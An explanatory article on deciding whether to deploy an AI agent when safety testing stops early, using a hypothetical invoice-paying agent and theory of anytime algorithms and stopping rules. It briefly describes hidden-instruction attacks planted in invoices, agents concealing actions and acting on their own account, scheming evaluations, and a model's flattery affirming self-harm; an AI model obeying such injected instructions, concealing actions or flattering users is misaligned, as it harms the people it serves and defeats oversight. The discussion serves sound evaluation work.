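# How to weigh incomplete but sound safety evidence when deciding to deploy AI

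## What is left when a safety evaluation stops early

A safety evaluation is an attempt to find out what an AI system can do, how it fails and what harm it could cause, usually before its developer releases it. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results. Evaluators can run out of time, skilled staff or computing power before they have examined everything they planned to. Their findings are then incomplete but may be correct about what they cover, and someone has to decide how much to rely on them.

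A hypothetical company has built an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human oversight, to check suppliers' invoices against orders and pay them. The company's safety checklist is the ten risk areas in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), written for the software security organisation OWASP. By the release date, the evaluators have finished six: hijacking of the agent's goals through hidden instructions, misuse of its tools, abuse of its identity and privileges, weaknesses in components from outside suppliers, unexpected code execution, and memory poisoning. They have not started on the other four, which are insecure communication between agents, failures that cascade from one system to the next, exploitation of people's trust in the agent, and rogue behaviour, where an agent conceals what it does and acts on its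 own account.

### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses *evaluation* broadly, for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or likely effects. Sending the agent an invoice with a hidden order to change the supplier's bank account, and watching what it does, is evaluation. *Verification* is narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, defines it as giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification, which defines how the system should behave. Verification could show that the payment software never releases more than €10,000 without a clerk's signature, but not whether €10,000 is a sensible limit.

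A method is *sound* if it asserts only what is true under its stated assumptions. A sound method can still leave many cases unsettled, and a checker that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every case as safe or unsafe. This is close to the usage in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), where a sound verifier produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and a complete one produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. By contrast, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it confirms every property that holds. By that definition, a program that searches for a failure and answers "safe" whenever it finds none is complete but not sound.

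*Coverage* is the share of inputs, situations or risks that an evaluation has examined. A coverage figure is meaningless unless the evaluators state what they are counting. ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers, defines coverage as the percentage of specified items that a set of tests has exercised. The simplest version is statement coverage, which the US standards agency NIST defines in its glossary as the percentage of a program's statements that the tests run. In the same evaluation, the invoice agent's evaluators have covered 60% of the risk areas, may have run 95% of the statements in the payment software, and have tried almost none of the texts that a supplier could put in an invoice.

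Counting areas equally is a choice, and *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) instead weights each item by the consequences of failure. If the company gave cascading failures and rogue behaviour three times the weight of the other areas, its coverage would drop from 60% to about 43%, six parts in fourteen. The same method counts only what lies inside a declared operating envelope, the range of use being evaluated. For a chatbot that answers questions about measles, questions about pneumonia do not count towards coverage, but tests of whether the chatbot declines them do. Scores from different envelopes are therefore not comparable, and a company could raise its score without running new tests by declaring a narrower envelope.

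Finally, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument is convincing. Six test reports on their own are not a safety case for the invoice agent, because they include no argument that those six tests are enough.

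### A proof, a clean record and a list of faults

An interrupted evaluation may still prove that a system is safe for some inputs. Suppose a verification tool is checking the software that guards payments, and it finishes the part for invoices in euros but runs out of time on foreign currencies. A conventional tool would report only that it had failed. Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011), in *Conditional Model Checking*, objected that this discards useful work, and had the tool report the condition under which it had proved the program safe. One of their examples is a program with two branches. The first counts to a million and then checks that the counter has reached that number, and the tool can prove that this check never fails. The second multiplies 5 by 6 and checks that the result is at least 5. This is obviously true, but the tool can't prove it because its logic does not handle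 the multiplication of variables. The tool therefore reports that the program is safe provided the second check holds.

For the company, this means a statement such as "no euro payment above €10,000 leaves without a signature". It holds for every euro invoice, including those nobody tested, which no amount of sampling could establish. But the statement is about the payment software, not the agent's judgement. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current methods cannot give strong assurances of this kind about the behaviour of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Such assurances are easier to get for the code and containment measures around a model.

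The proof is also only as good as its assumptions. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, stresses in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that a proof shows conformance to a specification, never correctness as such. If the specification covers only single payments, the agent can still settle an €18,000 invoice in two halves. The system analysed in the proof may also differ from the one in use. Verifiers for neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round. Szász and colleagues point out that in a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 if the machine rounds downwards, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. They built networks whose behaviour depends on such details of the machine, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

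The second possible product is a *clean record*, a set of tests in which the evaluators saw no failure, or no dangerous success. Suppose they sent the agent 400 invoices with hidden instructions and it obeyed none of them. Wayne points out that passed tests prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested. They can also prove it for all inputs if there are few enough to try every one, or if a separate proof shows that one input stands for a whole class and the testers try one from each class. Neither condition holds for free text written by strangers. Beyond the 400 invoices, the company has statistical evidence about attacks similar to those it tried, but it has to assume how similar the next attack will be.

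The third is a list of the faults found. In the tool-misuse area, the agent paid one invoice twice after the order system timed out, and it deleted a supplier's record when asked to tidy up duplicate entries. The evaluators have logs of both. The evaluation doesn't show how many other faults the agent has, so fixing these two may leave others.

### Why one fault outweighs many passed tests

"The agent never pays an invoice twice" is what computer scientists call a safety property, a statement that some bad thing never happens. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) distinguishes two forms of statement. A Σ₁ statement is a claim that at least one case of a certain kind exists, so a single example proves it. A Π₁ statement is a claim about every case. "This program is unsafe" is Σ₁, and one working exploit proves it. "This program is safe" is Π₁, and each passed test checks only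 one of an unlimited number of cases. No rule about when to stop searching changes this, because an attacker's failure to find an exploit covers only the inputs tried so far.

Incomplete coverage therefore limits what passed tests can show, but it doesn't weaken evidence of a failure. The double payment would disprove the claim that the agent never pays twice even if the evaluators had found it in the first hour and stopped there. The 400 failed hijacking attempts support a claim only about the kinds of invoices those 400 represent, and they don't show how the agent deals with other agents.

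*Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) describes a small program in which two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, each put a value on a shared stack and then take one off. With unlucky timing, one thread can overwrite what the other has just stored, and one of them then finds the stack empty. On an eight-core machine, this failure often took more than a thousand runs to appear, so a tester who stopped after 500 could easily have seen no failures. But writing out the unlucky order of steps and having a computer check it proves that the bug exists, however rarely it occurs.

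The fault does have to be real. Moine and colleagues propose requiring a machine-checked proof with each bug report because developers now receive a flood of false reports generated by language models, so many that the open-source project curl announced the end of its bug bounties. An AI agent produced such proofs for deliberately planted bugs at an average cost of under a dollar per bug. Verification tools raise false alarms too. In the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a solver is sound if its verdict "holds" is always right, but a sound solver that is incomplete may still return "violated" for a property that holds. An alarm therefore doesn't refute a safety claim until someone has reproduced the failure or proved that it can occur.

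Program logic has separate tools for proving programs correct and for finding bugs. According to *Outcome Logic* (2023), classical Hoare logic guarantees that every execution of a verified program behaves properly, while incorrectness logic guarantees that every bug it reports can really happen. Both are sound, but Hoare logic may fail to prove that a correct program is correct, and incorrectness logic may miss bugs in a faulty one.

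Safety decisions usually depend on showing that an AI system cannot do something, which is harder than showing that it can. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, observe that evaluations readily demonstrate a capability but rarely give rigorous evidence that it is absent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when a system passes 99.9% of a benchmark, the remaining 0.1% is more informative, because those failures are what a safety claim has to rule out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst there is. It gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose evaluations in April 2025 reportedly missed a degree of flattery that led it to affirm some users in self-harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*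 warns against reading an absence of identified risks as low risk, particularly where testers had limited access or resources. Time is one of those resources, so the warning applies to an evaluation that ran out of it.

A single fault disproves a claim that a system never fails, but not necessarily a claim that it rarely fails. If the company had claimed only that the agent pays fewer than one in 10,000 invoices twice, one double payment would not contradict the claim, and the evaluators would have to count the double payments. Many of the claims that matter in practice are about how often faults occur, because a safety case is an argument that a system is safe *enough*. The severity of the fault then matters as well as its existence.

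### True, wide or enough

It is easy to confuse whether a partial result is true, how much it covers, and whether it is enough for the decision at hand. These questions can have different answers for the invoice agent.

The first requirement is that the safety claim be true, and a long test record does not guarantee that. Suppose the test mail server had been stripping attachments, so that the hidden instructions never reached the agent. The log would still show 400 attempts and no successes, but the claim that the agent resisted 400 attacks would be false, and running 4,000 more tests on the same server would not correct it.

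Even if the server worked and all six reports are accurate, they can mislead if the company's summary reads "the agent passed its safety evaluation". *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that are allowed to see only some of the relevant documents, uses the term "unsafe completeness" for an answer that is correct on the visible evidence but presented as if nothing were missing. The benchmark also scores whether an agent identifies which areas are missing, which requirements this leaves unmet and which claims it affects. For the invoice agent, "some testing remains" is too vague for a manager to act on, so a more useful caveat would be "Nobody has tested what happens when a supplier's own agent sends the invoice".

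Whether the evidence is enough depends on facts outside the evaluation, starting with how rare a harm must be for the company to accept it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows this with AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. If the harm occurs at a rate of about one in a hundred, a laboratory may claim that the result has shifted the odds towards safety tenfold. If the rate is one in ten thousand, the same benchmark supports only the claim that the rate is below one in 174, so the harm could still be more than fifty times as frequent as feared.

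Full coverage would not settle the matter either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers built counter-cases against the main supports of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming (covertly working against its developers). Their objection applied to the evaluations as a whole, which observed behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim was that dangerous internal capabilities were absent. The reviewers held that behavioural tests alone cannot give the assurance that a high-stakes deployment needs, an objection that would stand even if every test result were accurate.

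Even very little coverage can be enough to make a decision. If the company's rule is that no agent with an unrepaired double-payment fault goes live, one confirmed log of that fault is enough to rule out release, regardless of what tests in the four remaining areas would have found.

Which gaps matter also depends on the deployment being considered. Suppose the company considers a month's trial in one department instead of a full release, with the agent having no contact with other agents and a clerk approving every payment. Two of the four unexamined areas, communication between agents and cascading failures, then matter much less. A third matters more, because the trial's safety depends on the clerk noticing when something is wrong, and nobody has yet tested whether the agent's fluent explanations would persuade a clerk to approve a bad payment.

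## Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

The invoice agent's evaluators assessed the risk areas one at a time and had four left when the release date came. They could have arranged the same work so that they would lose less by stopping early. Computer scientists have studied how to do this in programs since the late 1980s. Their central concept is the *anytime algorithm*, which a user can stop at any moment to get the best result so far. The result usually improves the longer the algorithm runs.

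### Where the idea came from

The term "anytime algorithm" dates from Dean and Boddy's 1988 paper *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, which describes a hypothetical robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end. Analyzing the image for longer makes a correct answer more likely, but an answer that comes too late is useless. The time available also varies, because objects may arrive in bunches and the belt may speed up. Dean and Boddy therefore wanted procedures that a scheduler could suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that would give some answer whenever they stopped, and whose answers improved with time in a well-behaved way.

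A year earlier, Horvitz had reached a similar idea, known as flexible computation, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*. He was working on programs that advise doctors, and a complete analysis of a patient's condition can take longer than the patient can wait. Horvitz objected to treating an unfinished result as worthless, since even a partly sorted file has some value. He wanted the value of a result to rise smoothly with computing time, never fall, and reach the ideal value given enough time. He also warned that methods that keep a usable partial result ready are typically slower to reach the complete solution.

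Larger systems combine several such procedures. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, gives the example of a speech recogniser that classifies the speaker's gender and accent, proposes possible sentences, and then checks which of them are linguistically valid. Each part does better with more time, so the designer has to divide the total time among them. Stuart Russell and Zilberstein studied this composition problem in 1991. A chain of anytime algorithms is often not an anytime algorithm itself. If the best use of ten seconds is to spend three on classifying the speaker, five on proposing sentences and two on checking them, a user who stops the program after three seconds gets the speaker's gender and accent but no sentence.

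### What makes a partial result usable

Zilberstein's 1996 survey, *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, lists the properties that an anytime algorithm should have. The quality of its results should be *measurable*, so that someone can determine how good a result is, and *recognisable*, so that the program can determine this quickly while it runs. Quality can be measurable without being recognisable. For example, the quality of a delivery robot's route is how close it is in length to the shortest possible route. A researcher can work that out afterwards, but the robot can't while it is still searching.

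Quality should also be *monotonic*, meaning it doesn't fall as time passes, and *consistent*, meaning a given amount of time leads to roughly the same quality on each run. The procedure should have *diminishing returns*, with the largest improvements coming early. A user should be able to interrupt it and still get an answer, and to suspend it and resume it later with little overhead.

Zilberstein distinguishes three kinds of quality: certainty (how likely the result is to be correct), accuracy (how close it is to the exact answer) and specificity (how detailed it is). A result that gains specificity is correct from the start and only becomes more detailed. *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning* (Greenwald and Zilberstein, 2003) gives the example of a medical program that has identified a penetrating injury but not yet the kind of instrument that caused it.

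Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, in *Bounded Conditioning*, describe a method whose accuracy is recognisable at every moment. It calculates a probability, such as that of a diagnosis, by splitting the problem into separate cases. Each case $i$ has a weight $w_i$, its probability given the evidence, and the exact answer is the weighted sum of the probabilities $p_i$ within the cases:

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

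When the program stops, some of the $p_i$ are still missing, but each must lie between 0 and 1. Filling in 0 for all of them gives a lower bound on the answer, and filling in 1 gives an upper bound. The gap between the bounds equals the total weight of the unsolved cases.

Suppose four cases have weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the program has solved the first two, finding probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The lower bound is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.11. The upper bound is 0.11 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.31. A doctor who would treat only above 0.4 can already decide not to, although half of the cases are unsolved.

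The weights determine how fast the gap closes. Horvitz and colleagues consider a problem that splits on fifteen two-valued variables into 2¹⁵, or 32,768, cases. If all the cases are equally likely, the program has to solve half of them to halve the gap. If each variable takes one of its values with probability 0.75, the heaviest case alone carries about 1.3% of the weight, more than 400 times an equal share. The program solves the heaviest cases first, so the gap closes much faster early on.

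### Contract algorithms and the factor of four

A user can stop an *interruptible* algorithm at any moment and get a result. A *contract* algorithm also gives better results with more time, but its running time must be set before it starts, and it may return nothing useful if it stops early. One example from Greenwald and Zilberstein is a tree search whose depth the programmer sets to fit the deadline. Contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain, according to *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002), but they may have trouble using the extra time if the deadline moves back.

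Suppose the invoice company tests its agent in simulated accounting periods. The agent handles invoices for a fixed number of days, then the evaluators close the books and reconcile every payment. A longer period gives a better result, but the evaluators get no result if they stop before the period ends, and nobody knows when management will ask for one. The standard solution, which Russell and Zilberstein proposed in 1991, is to repeat the test, doubling its length each time. The evaluators run it for one day, then two, four and eight. When management asks, they report the result of the longest finished run.

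The worst moment to be asked is just before a run ends, because the evaluators have spent the time and do not yet have the result. *Contract Scheduling with Predictions* illustrates this with an interruption at time 14. The run of length 8 would have ended at time 15, so the longest finished run has length 4. The evaluators have used 14 days to get what they could have had in 4, a ratio of 3.5. At the very end of day 15, the ratio reaches 15/4, or 3.75. More generally, if the interrupted run has length $2^k$, the last finished run has length $2^{k-1}$, and the ratio of time spent to useful time approaches

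$$\frac{1+2+4+\dots+2^k}{2^{k-1}}=\frac{2^{k+1}-1}{2^{k-1}}=4-\frac{1}{2^{k-1}}$$

For successive runs this gives 3, 3.5, 3.75, 3.875 and so on, approaching four but never reaching it. This limit is the *acceleration ratio*. Bernstein and colleagues explain that it is how many times faster the repeated version would have to run to guarantee the same quality as a single run with the deadline known in advance.

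Doubling is the best choice among schedules that grow by a fixed factor. If each run is $b$ times as long as the one before, the ratio is $b^2/(b-1)$, as *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021) reports. Since $(b-2)^2 \ge 0$, $b^2$ is at least $4(b-1)$, so the ratio is at least four. Tripling the length and increasing it by half both give 4.5. With tripling, the interrupted run is too long, and with the smaller increase, evaluators spend too much time on short runs that later ones replace. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no sequence of runs on a single processor has a ratio below four, even if the run lengths don't grow by a fixed factor.

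*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) discusses schedules that improve the factor by using a forecast of the deadline. If the forecast is exactly right, the evaluators can shift the runs so that one finishes just in time. That run takes up half of the total time, so the factor falls to two, and it still never exceeds four if the forecast is wrong. But if management asks even an hour early, the last run is lost and the factor goes back to nearly four. A forecast that gives a probability distribution over deadlines guarantees a factor of about 2.77 on average, and in the hardest case for such forecasts the loss grows gradually with the error.

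More processors also help. By the formula that Bernstein and colleagues proved, the best possible ratio is about 2.6 with two processors and about 1.4 with ten. All these figures rest on the assumption, pointed out by Greenwald and Zilberstein, that each run can use nothing from the runs before it.

### Performance profiles

A *performance profile* describes how the quality of a procedure's result depends on the time it has. Dean and Boddy compared several shapes. In a one-shot profile, quality is zero until a certain moment, then jumps to its final value. In others, quality rises in a straight line, with or without a ceiling, or rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Zilberstein illustrates diminishing returns with the curve $Q(t)=1-e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ sets how fast quality approaches 1.

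Since the same amount of time does not always lead to the same quality, Greenwald and Zilberstein distinguish several kinds of profile. A *probabilistic* profile gives the whole distribution $\Pr(q \mid t)$, the probability of reaching quality $q$ after time $t$. An *expected* profile reduces this to the average:

$$Q(t)=\sum_q q\,\Pr(q \mid t)$$

A *conditional* profile takes account of the quality of the input as well, because a planner with a poor map will produce a poor route however long it runs:

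$$Q(q_{\text{in}},t)=\sum_q q\,\Pr(q \mid q_{\text{in}},t)$$

To build a profile, developers run the procedure on representative problems and record the quality of the results at intervals. Suppose that in twenty earlier evaluations, the invoice company planted four faults in a copy of the agent and recorded the share its testers had found after one, two, four and eight days. The invented figures below form a probabilistic profile, with the expected profile in the last column.

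| Days of testing | One fault found (0.25) | Two found (0.50) | Three found (0.75) | All four found (1.00) | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

The first day brings expected quality to 0.38, while the last four days add only 0.11. The factor of four measures lost time, and the loss in quality here is smaller, because two of the eight days give two thirds of the expected quality. With a one-shot profile, a quarter of the time could give nothing.

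A profile can also give a single figure when the deadline is uncertain. Liu (2026), in *Terminal Symmetry as a Carrier of Asymmetric Process Knowledge*, studied programs that plan construction tasks, such as assembling parts, where checking each proposed step takes substantial resources. Liu scored each program by its chance of completing a checked solution before a randomly chosen budget ran out. Similarly, if the company thinks stops after one, two, four and eight days are equally likely, it can average the last column of the table to get an expected quality of about 0.59.

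Researchers now measure such profiles for language models. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026), a model first writes out its full reasoning on a problem. The experimenters then cut the reasoning off at several lengths and ask for a final answer from each fragment. The average scores at these lengths form an expected profile, with tokens (pieces of text) in place of time.

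Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut off models' reasoning at points between 10% and 90% of its full length, on mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning, so the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms. But after an early cut, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make the answer up to ten times as long. They also tried telling models to hurry instead of cutting them off. On harder problems, some models then dropped their reasoning at once and gave a wrong answer, which accounted for over 90% of the new errors. A company that uses a language model to review its agent's payment logs therefore shouldn't assume that a hurried review will be only slightly worse than a full one.

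### How far a safety evaluation fits

Applying this theory to safety evaluations is an extrapolation, because none of the research is about them. Safety evaluations involve human testers, software that changes during testing, and sometimes an opponent. The theory applies much better to some kinds of evaluation than to others.

A proved bound fits well because its quality is recognisable. Suppose euro invoices make up 80% of the agent's payments and the verification tool has finished the proof for those. By the same reasoning as in bounded conditioning, at most 20% of payments can break the signature rule, and the company knows this when the work stops. The figure assumes that the mix of payments stays the same, but a fraudster who learns about the gap will change the mix by sending invoices in dollars.

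Progress is much harder to recognise for a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, because nobody knows the total number of faults. A team that has found five faults in four days may be nearly finished or may have barely started. Planting faults, as in the table, makes it possible to measure the share the team finds, but only of faults that a colleague could think of, and the real ones may be harder to find. Gains in specificity are easier to see. For example, "the agent obeys hidden instructions" may become "the agent obeys hidden instructions in the footer of a PDF from an existing supplier", which helps whoever has to repair the fault.

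Monotonicity holds for only some results of an evaluation. A log of a double payment stays valid however long testing continues, but the overall estimate of the agent's safety can go up and down. A route-finding program can keep its answer from getting worse by storing the shortest route found so far, because route lengths can be compared directly. An evaluator who kept only the "best" of several test reports would probably be keeping the most flattering one, so all of them have to be kept. If the developers repair the agent halfway through testing, the tests passed earlier apply to the old version, and the company may have less evidence about the repaired agent after two weeks than it had about the original after one.

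Consistency is often poor, since much depends on who does the testing. In the table, the expected quality after two days is 0.53, but in 30% of the evaluations the testers had found only one of the four faults. Greenwald and Zilberstein warn that an expected profile is not enough when the spread is wide. A company that cares most about the bad cases should look at the whole row of probabilities rather than its average.

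Testers usually find the obvious faults first, so diminishing returns are plausible but not guaranteed. With the stack bug that Moine and colleagues described, a graph of faults found against runs would often have stayed flat for a long time. A red team can likewise fail for two weeks and then discover a trick that works on half of the agent's tools. Testers who treat a flat stretch as a sign that few faults remain are assuming diminishing returns without evidence.

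Evaluators have more control over whether stopping early leaves them with anything useful. A benchmark of 1,000 test invoices, sorted by type of attack and scored as a weighted average over all the types, is a contract algorithm. Halfway through, the evaluators have complete results for some types, none for others and no overall score. If they shuffle the invoices first, they can estimate the score from the first 500, which are a random sample. Shuffling loses them almost nothing, and the factor of four doesn't apply, because the second 500 results add to the first instead of replacing them. The estimate can still mislead if they stop because the results look good. The simulated accounting periods are different, because a fault that appears only in the month-end reconciliation won't show up in any number of one-day trials. For tests like these, runs of increasing length make sense. A fixed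 suite is also reasonable when the deadline is firm, since Dean and Boddy found that one-shot procedures do well if the available time hardly varies and the designers have tuned the procedure to it.

The company could have gone round all ten risk areas with short tests and then gone round again with longer ones, instead of finishing one area before starting the next. Greenwald and Zilberstein give a ratio of 28.53 for ten problems on one processor, when each run is a tenth longer than the one before and the user may ask about whichever problem has had the least work. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* establishes the best possible ratio for any number of problems and processors. At a ratio of 28.53, a single team of evaluators stopped at the worst moment after 57 working days has a finished two-day test of even the least-tested area. If the team had known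 the deadline, it could have given each area 5.7 days, so not knowing it shortens that test by a factor of about 2.9. Under the original plan, the least-tested area has had no time. Treating the areas equally is only a starting point, and dividing the time according to risk is a separate problem.

An evaluation is also harder to pause and resume than a program, whose exact state a computer can store. During a three-month break, the company's testers may move to other projects, the supplier may update the underlying model, and the accounts department may change its approval rules. The company then has to repeat some of the work before it can add new results to the old ones.

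Even a carefully measured profile may not fit the next system. Greenwald and Zilberstein note that profiles are sensitive to the size and type of the problem, and suggest separate profiles for different classes of input. That works when the new problem belongs to a known class. Suppose the twenty evaluations behind the table were all of agents without long-term memory, and the new agent has it. After four days, the testers have found one of the four planted faults, when the company expected nearly three based on the table. The new agent's faults may take longer to find, perhaps because some appear only after weeks of stored conversations. If nobody had planted any faults and the testers had found one real fault in those four days, the company could easily have concluded that the new agent was safer than the old ones, when it had just as many faults and the testers were finding them more slowly.

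## When to stop testing and how to divide the time

A performance profile shows how much another day of testing is likely to improve the result. To decide whether that day is worthwhile, the company also has to know what a better result is worth and what the delay costs. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, put both into a *time-dependent utility* function $U(q,t)$, which is the value of having a result of quality $q$ at time $t$. In the simplest case, the function splits into the value of the result itself and the cost of the time:

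$$U(q,t)=U_I(q)-U_C(t)$$

The effect of delay can't always be separated from the value of the decision. In an emergency, waiting makes even the right treatment less valuable. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, measured this loss in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) per second of delay. For the invoice agent, a cost per day is a reasonable approximation.

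### What another day is worth

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, define the *expected value of computation* as the net benefit that a program can expect from computing further before it acts. If $v$ is the current result, $v'$ a possible later one, and $r$ and $r'$ the resources spent by each point, then

$$\mathrm{EVC}=\Big[\sum_{v'}u_o(v')\,p(v'\mid r')-u_o(v)\Big]-\big[u_i(r')-u_i(r)\big]$$

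The first bracket is the expected improvement in the result, and the second is the extra cost. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a very similar concept, the *value of computation*, for programs that play games. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes this value as including the benefits and costs of any sensible computations that follow, and gives stopping a value of zero. The program therefore stops when no available computation has a positive value.

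The same reasoning applies to a day of testing. Suppose the company would expect to lose 8 if it released the invoice agent untested, counting in units of €10,000. After $t$ days of testing and repair, the expected loss is $8e^{-t/2}$. Each day of delay costs 1, mostly for the testers and the copy of the accounting system that they use. The total to minimise is

$$8e^{-t/2}+t$$

After $t$ days, further testing reduces the expected loss at a rate of $4e^{-t/2}$ per day. Testing is worth continuing until this rate falls to 1, the loss from each day of delay. This happens when $e^{-t/2}=1/4$, so $t=2\ln 4$, or about 2.8 days. The remaining expected loss is then 8/4 = 2. The figures for whole days are as follows.

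| Days of testing | Expected loss remaining | Reduction from the last day | Loss plus cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | | 8.00 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 3.15 | 5.85 |
| 2 | 2.94 | 1.91 | 4.94 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 1.16 | 4.79 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 5.08 |

The third day is barely worth its cost and the fourth is not, although the fourth would still make the agent safer.

With a curve of this shape, the loss that remains when testing stops depends only on the cost of delay. If the agent started with an expected loss of 16 instead of 8, the company would test for about 4.2 days and still stop at a loss of 2. If delay cost 2 a day instead of 1, the company would stop testing the original agent after 1.4 days, at a loss of 4. A company with a higher cost of delay can therefore follow the rule correctly and still end up with a more dangerous agent.

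### Stopping without releasing

Suppose that after 2.8 days, the company learns that the agent will save it only 1.5, because a large department has decided to keep its own system. Releasing the agent would save 1.5 and cost an expected 2, for a net loss of 0.5. One more day of testing would reduce the expected loss to about 1.2, so releasing the agent would then gain 0.3, but the day of testing costs 1. Longer testing doesn't help either. The company should therefore stop testing and not release the agent.

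Concluding that more testing is not worth it is therefore different from concluding that the evidence suffices. The company decides whether to keep testing by comparing the cost of another day with its benefit. It decides whether the evidence suffices by comparing the remaining loss with the value of release, or with whatever limit it has set on acceptable risk. If the agent would save 3, the company should release it after the same 2.8 days of testing, with the same evidence.

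The original plan should count the full cost of testing, even though money already spent no longer matters at this point. Testing for 2.8 days and then releasing costs 4.8 in total, including the remaining loss, so a company that knew from the start that the agent would save only 1.5, or even 3, should not have begun testing.

A limit on acceptable risk can also change when to stop. Suppose the company may not release any agent with an expected loss above 1, and this agent would save 3. Reaching the limit takes 4.2 days of testing, 1.4 more than the company would choose without the limit. The extra days cost 1.4 but allow a release with a net value of 3 − 1 = 2, so they are worthwhile. If the company ignored the limit when deciding how long to test, it would stop too early and be unable to release the agent.

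Horvitz and Rutledge's medical program, Protos, shows both reasons for stopping. It calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability that a patient had a life-threatening breathing problem rather than a minor reaction, and the bounds tightened as it ran. The life-threatening problem required ventilation, which is itself dangerous, and Protos would recommend it if the probability exceeded a threshold. In an urgent version of the case, Protos stopped after 20 seconds because the expected benefit of more computing no longer exceeded the harm from delay. It used the midpoint of its bounds and recommended against ventilation. In a less urgent version, it ran for 40 seconds, until the upper bound fell below the threshold and further calculation from the same evidence could not have changed the recommendation.

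The full calculation later confirmed the 20-second recommendation, but Horvitz and Rutledge note that this doesn't always happen. Protos had to act on an uncertain answer because leaving the patient untreated also had consequences. A company with a new invoice agent is usually under less pressure to decide, since its clerks can keep paying invoices in the meantime.

### A finding has to change something

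The curve in the example falls because the company repairs the faults its testers find, since testing alone doesn't make an agent safer. Without repairs, a test can still reduce losses by changing the decision about release, but a test that changes neither the agent nor the decision has no value.

Suppose an agent would save a company 3, but there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault that would cost 10. Releasing it without a test is worth 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1 on average. A perfect test would let the company release the agent only if it is sound, which is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, so the test is worth up to 1.4. If the company could also repair the fault for 1, the average would rise to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, and the test would be worth 1.8. But if management has promised customers a release on Monday and will keep that promise whatever the testers find, the average stays at 1 and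 the test is worth nothing.

Horvitz and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for a program the expected value of perfect computation. This is the value of knowing the final answer at once, and it limits how much computing is worth doing. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues proved a related limit for choices that depend on a series of tests with a fixed cost. Under the best possible rule, the average number of tests is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one test. If the company can't repair the agent and each test costs 0.1, it should plan on no more than 14 tests on average.

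In an unlucky case, the number of tests can be higher. Hay and colleagues compare an option that is equally likely to have a success rate of one in three or two in three with an alternative that succeeds half the time. Each success doubles the odds that the option is the better one, and each failure halves them. After equal numbers of successes and failures, the tester knows no more about which is better than at the start. If each test uses few enough resources, the tester should continue from there, so a long run of mixed results can use more resources than the decision was worth. They use this example to refute the intuitive idea that a sensible decision-maker never puts more resources into deciding than the decision is worth.

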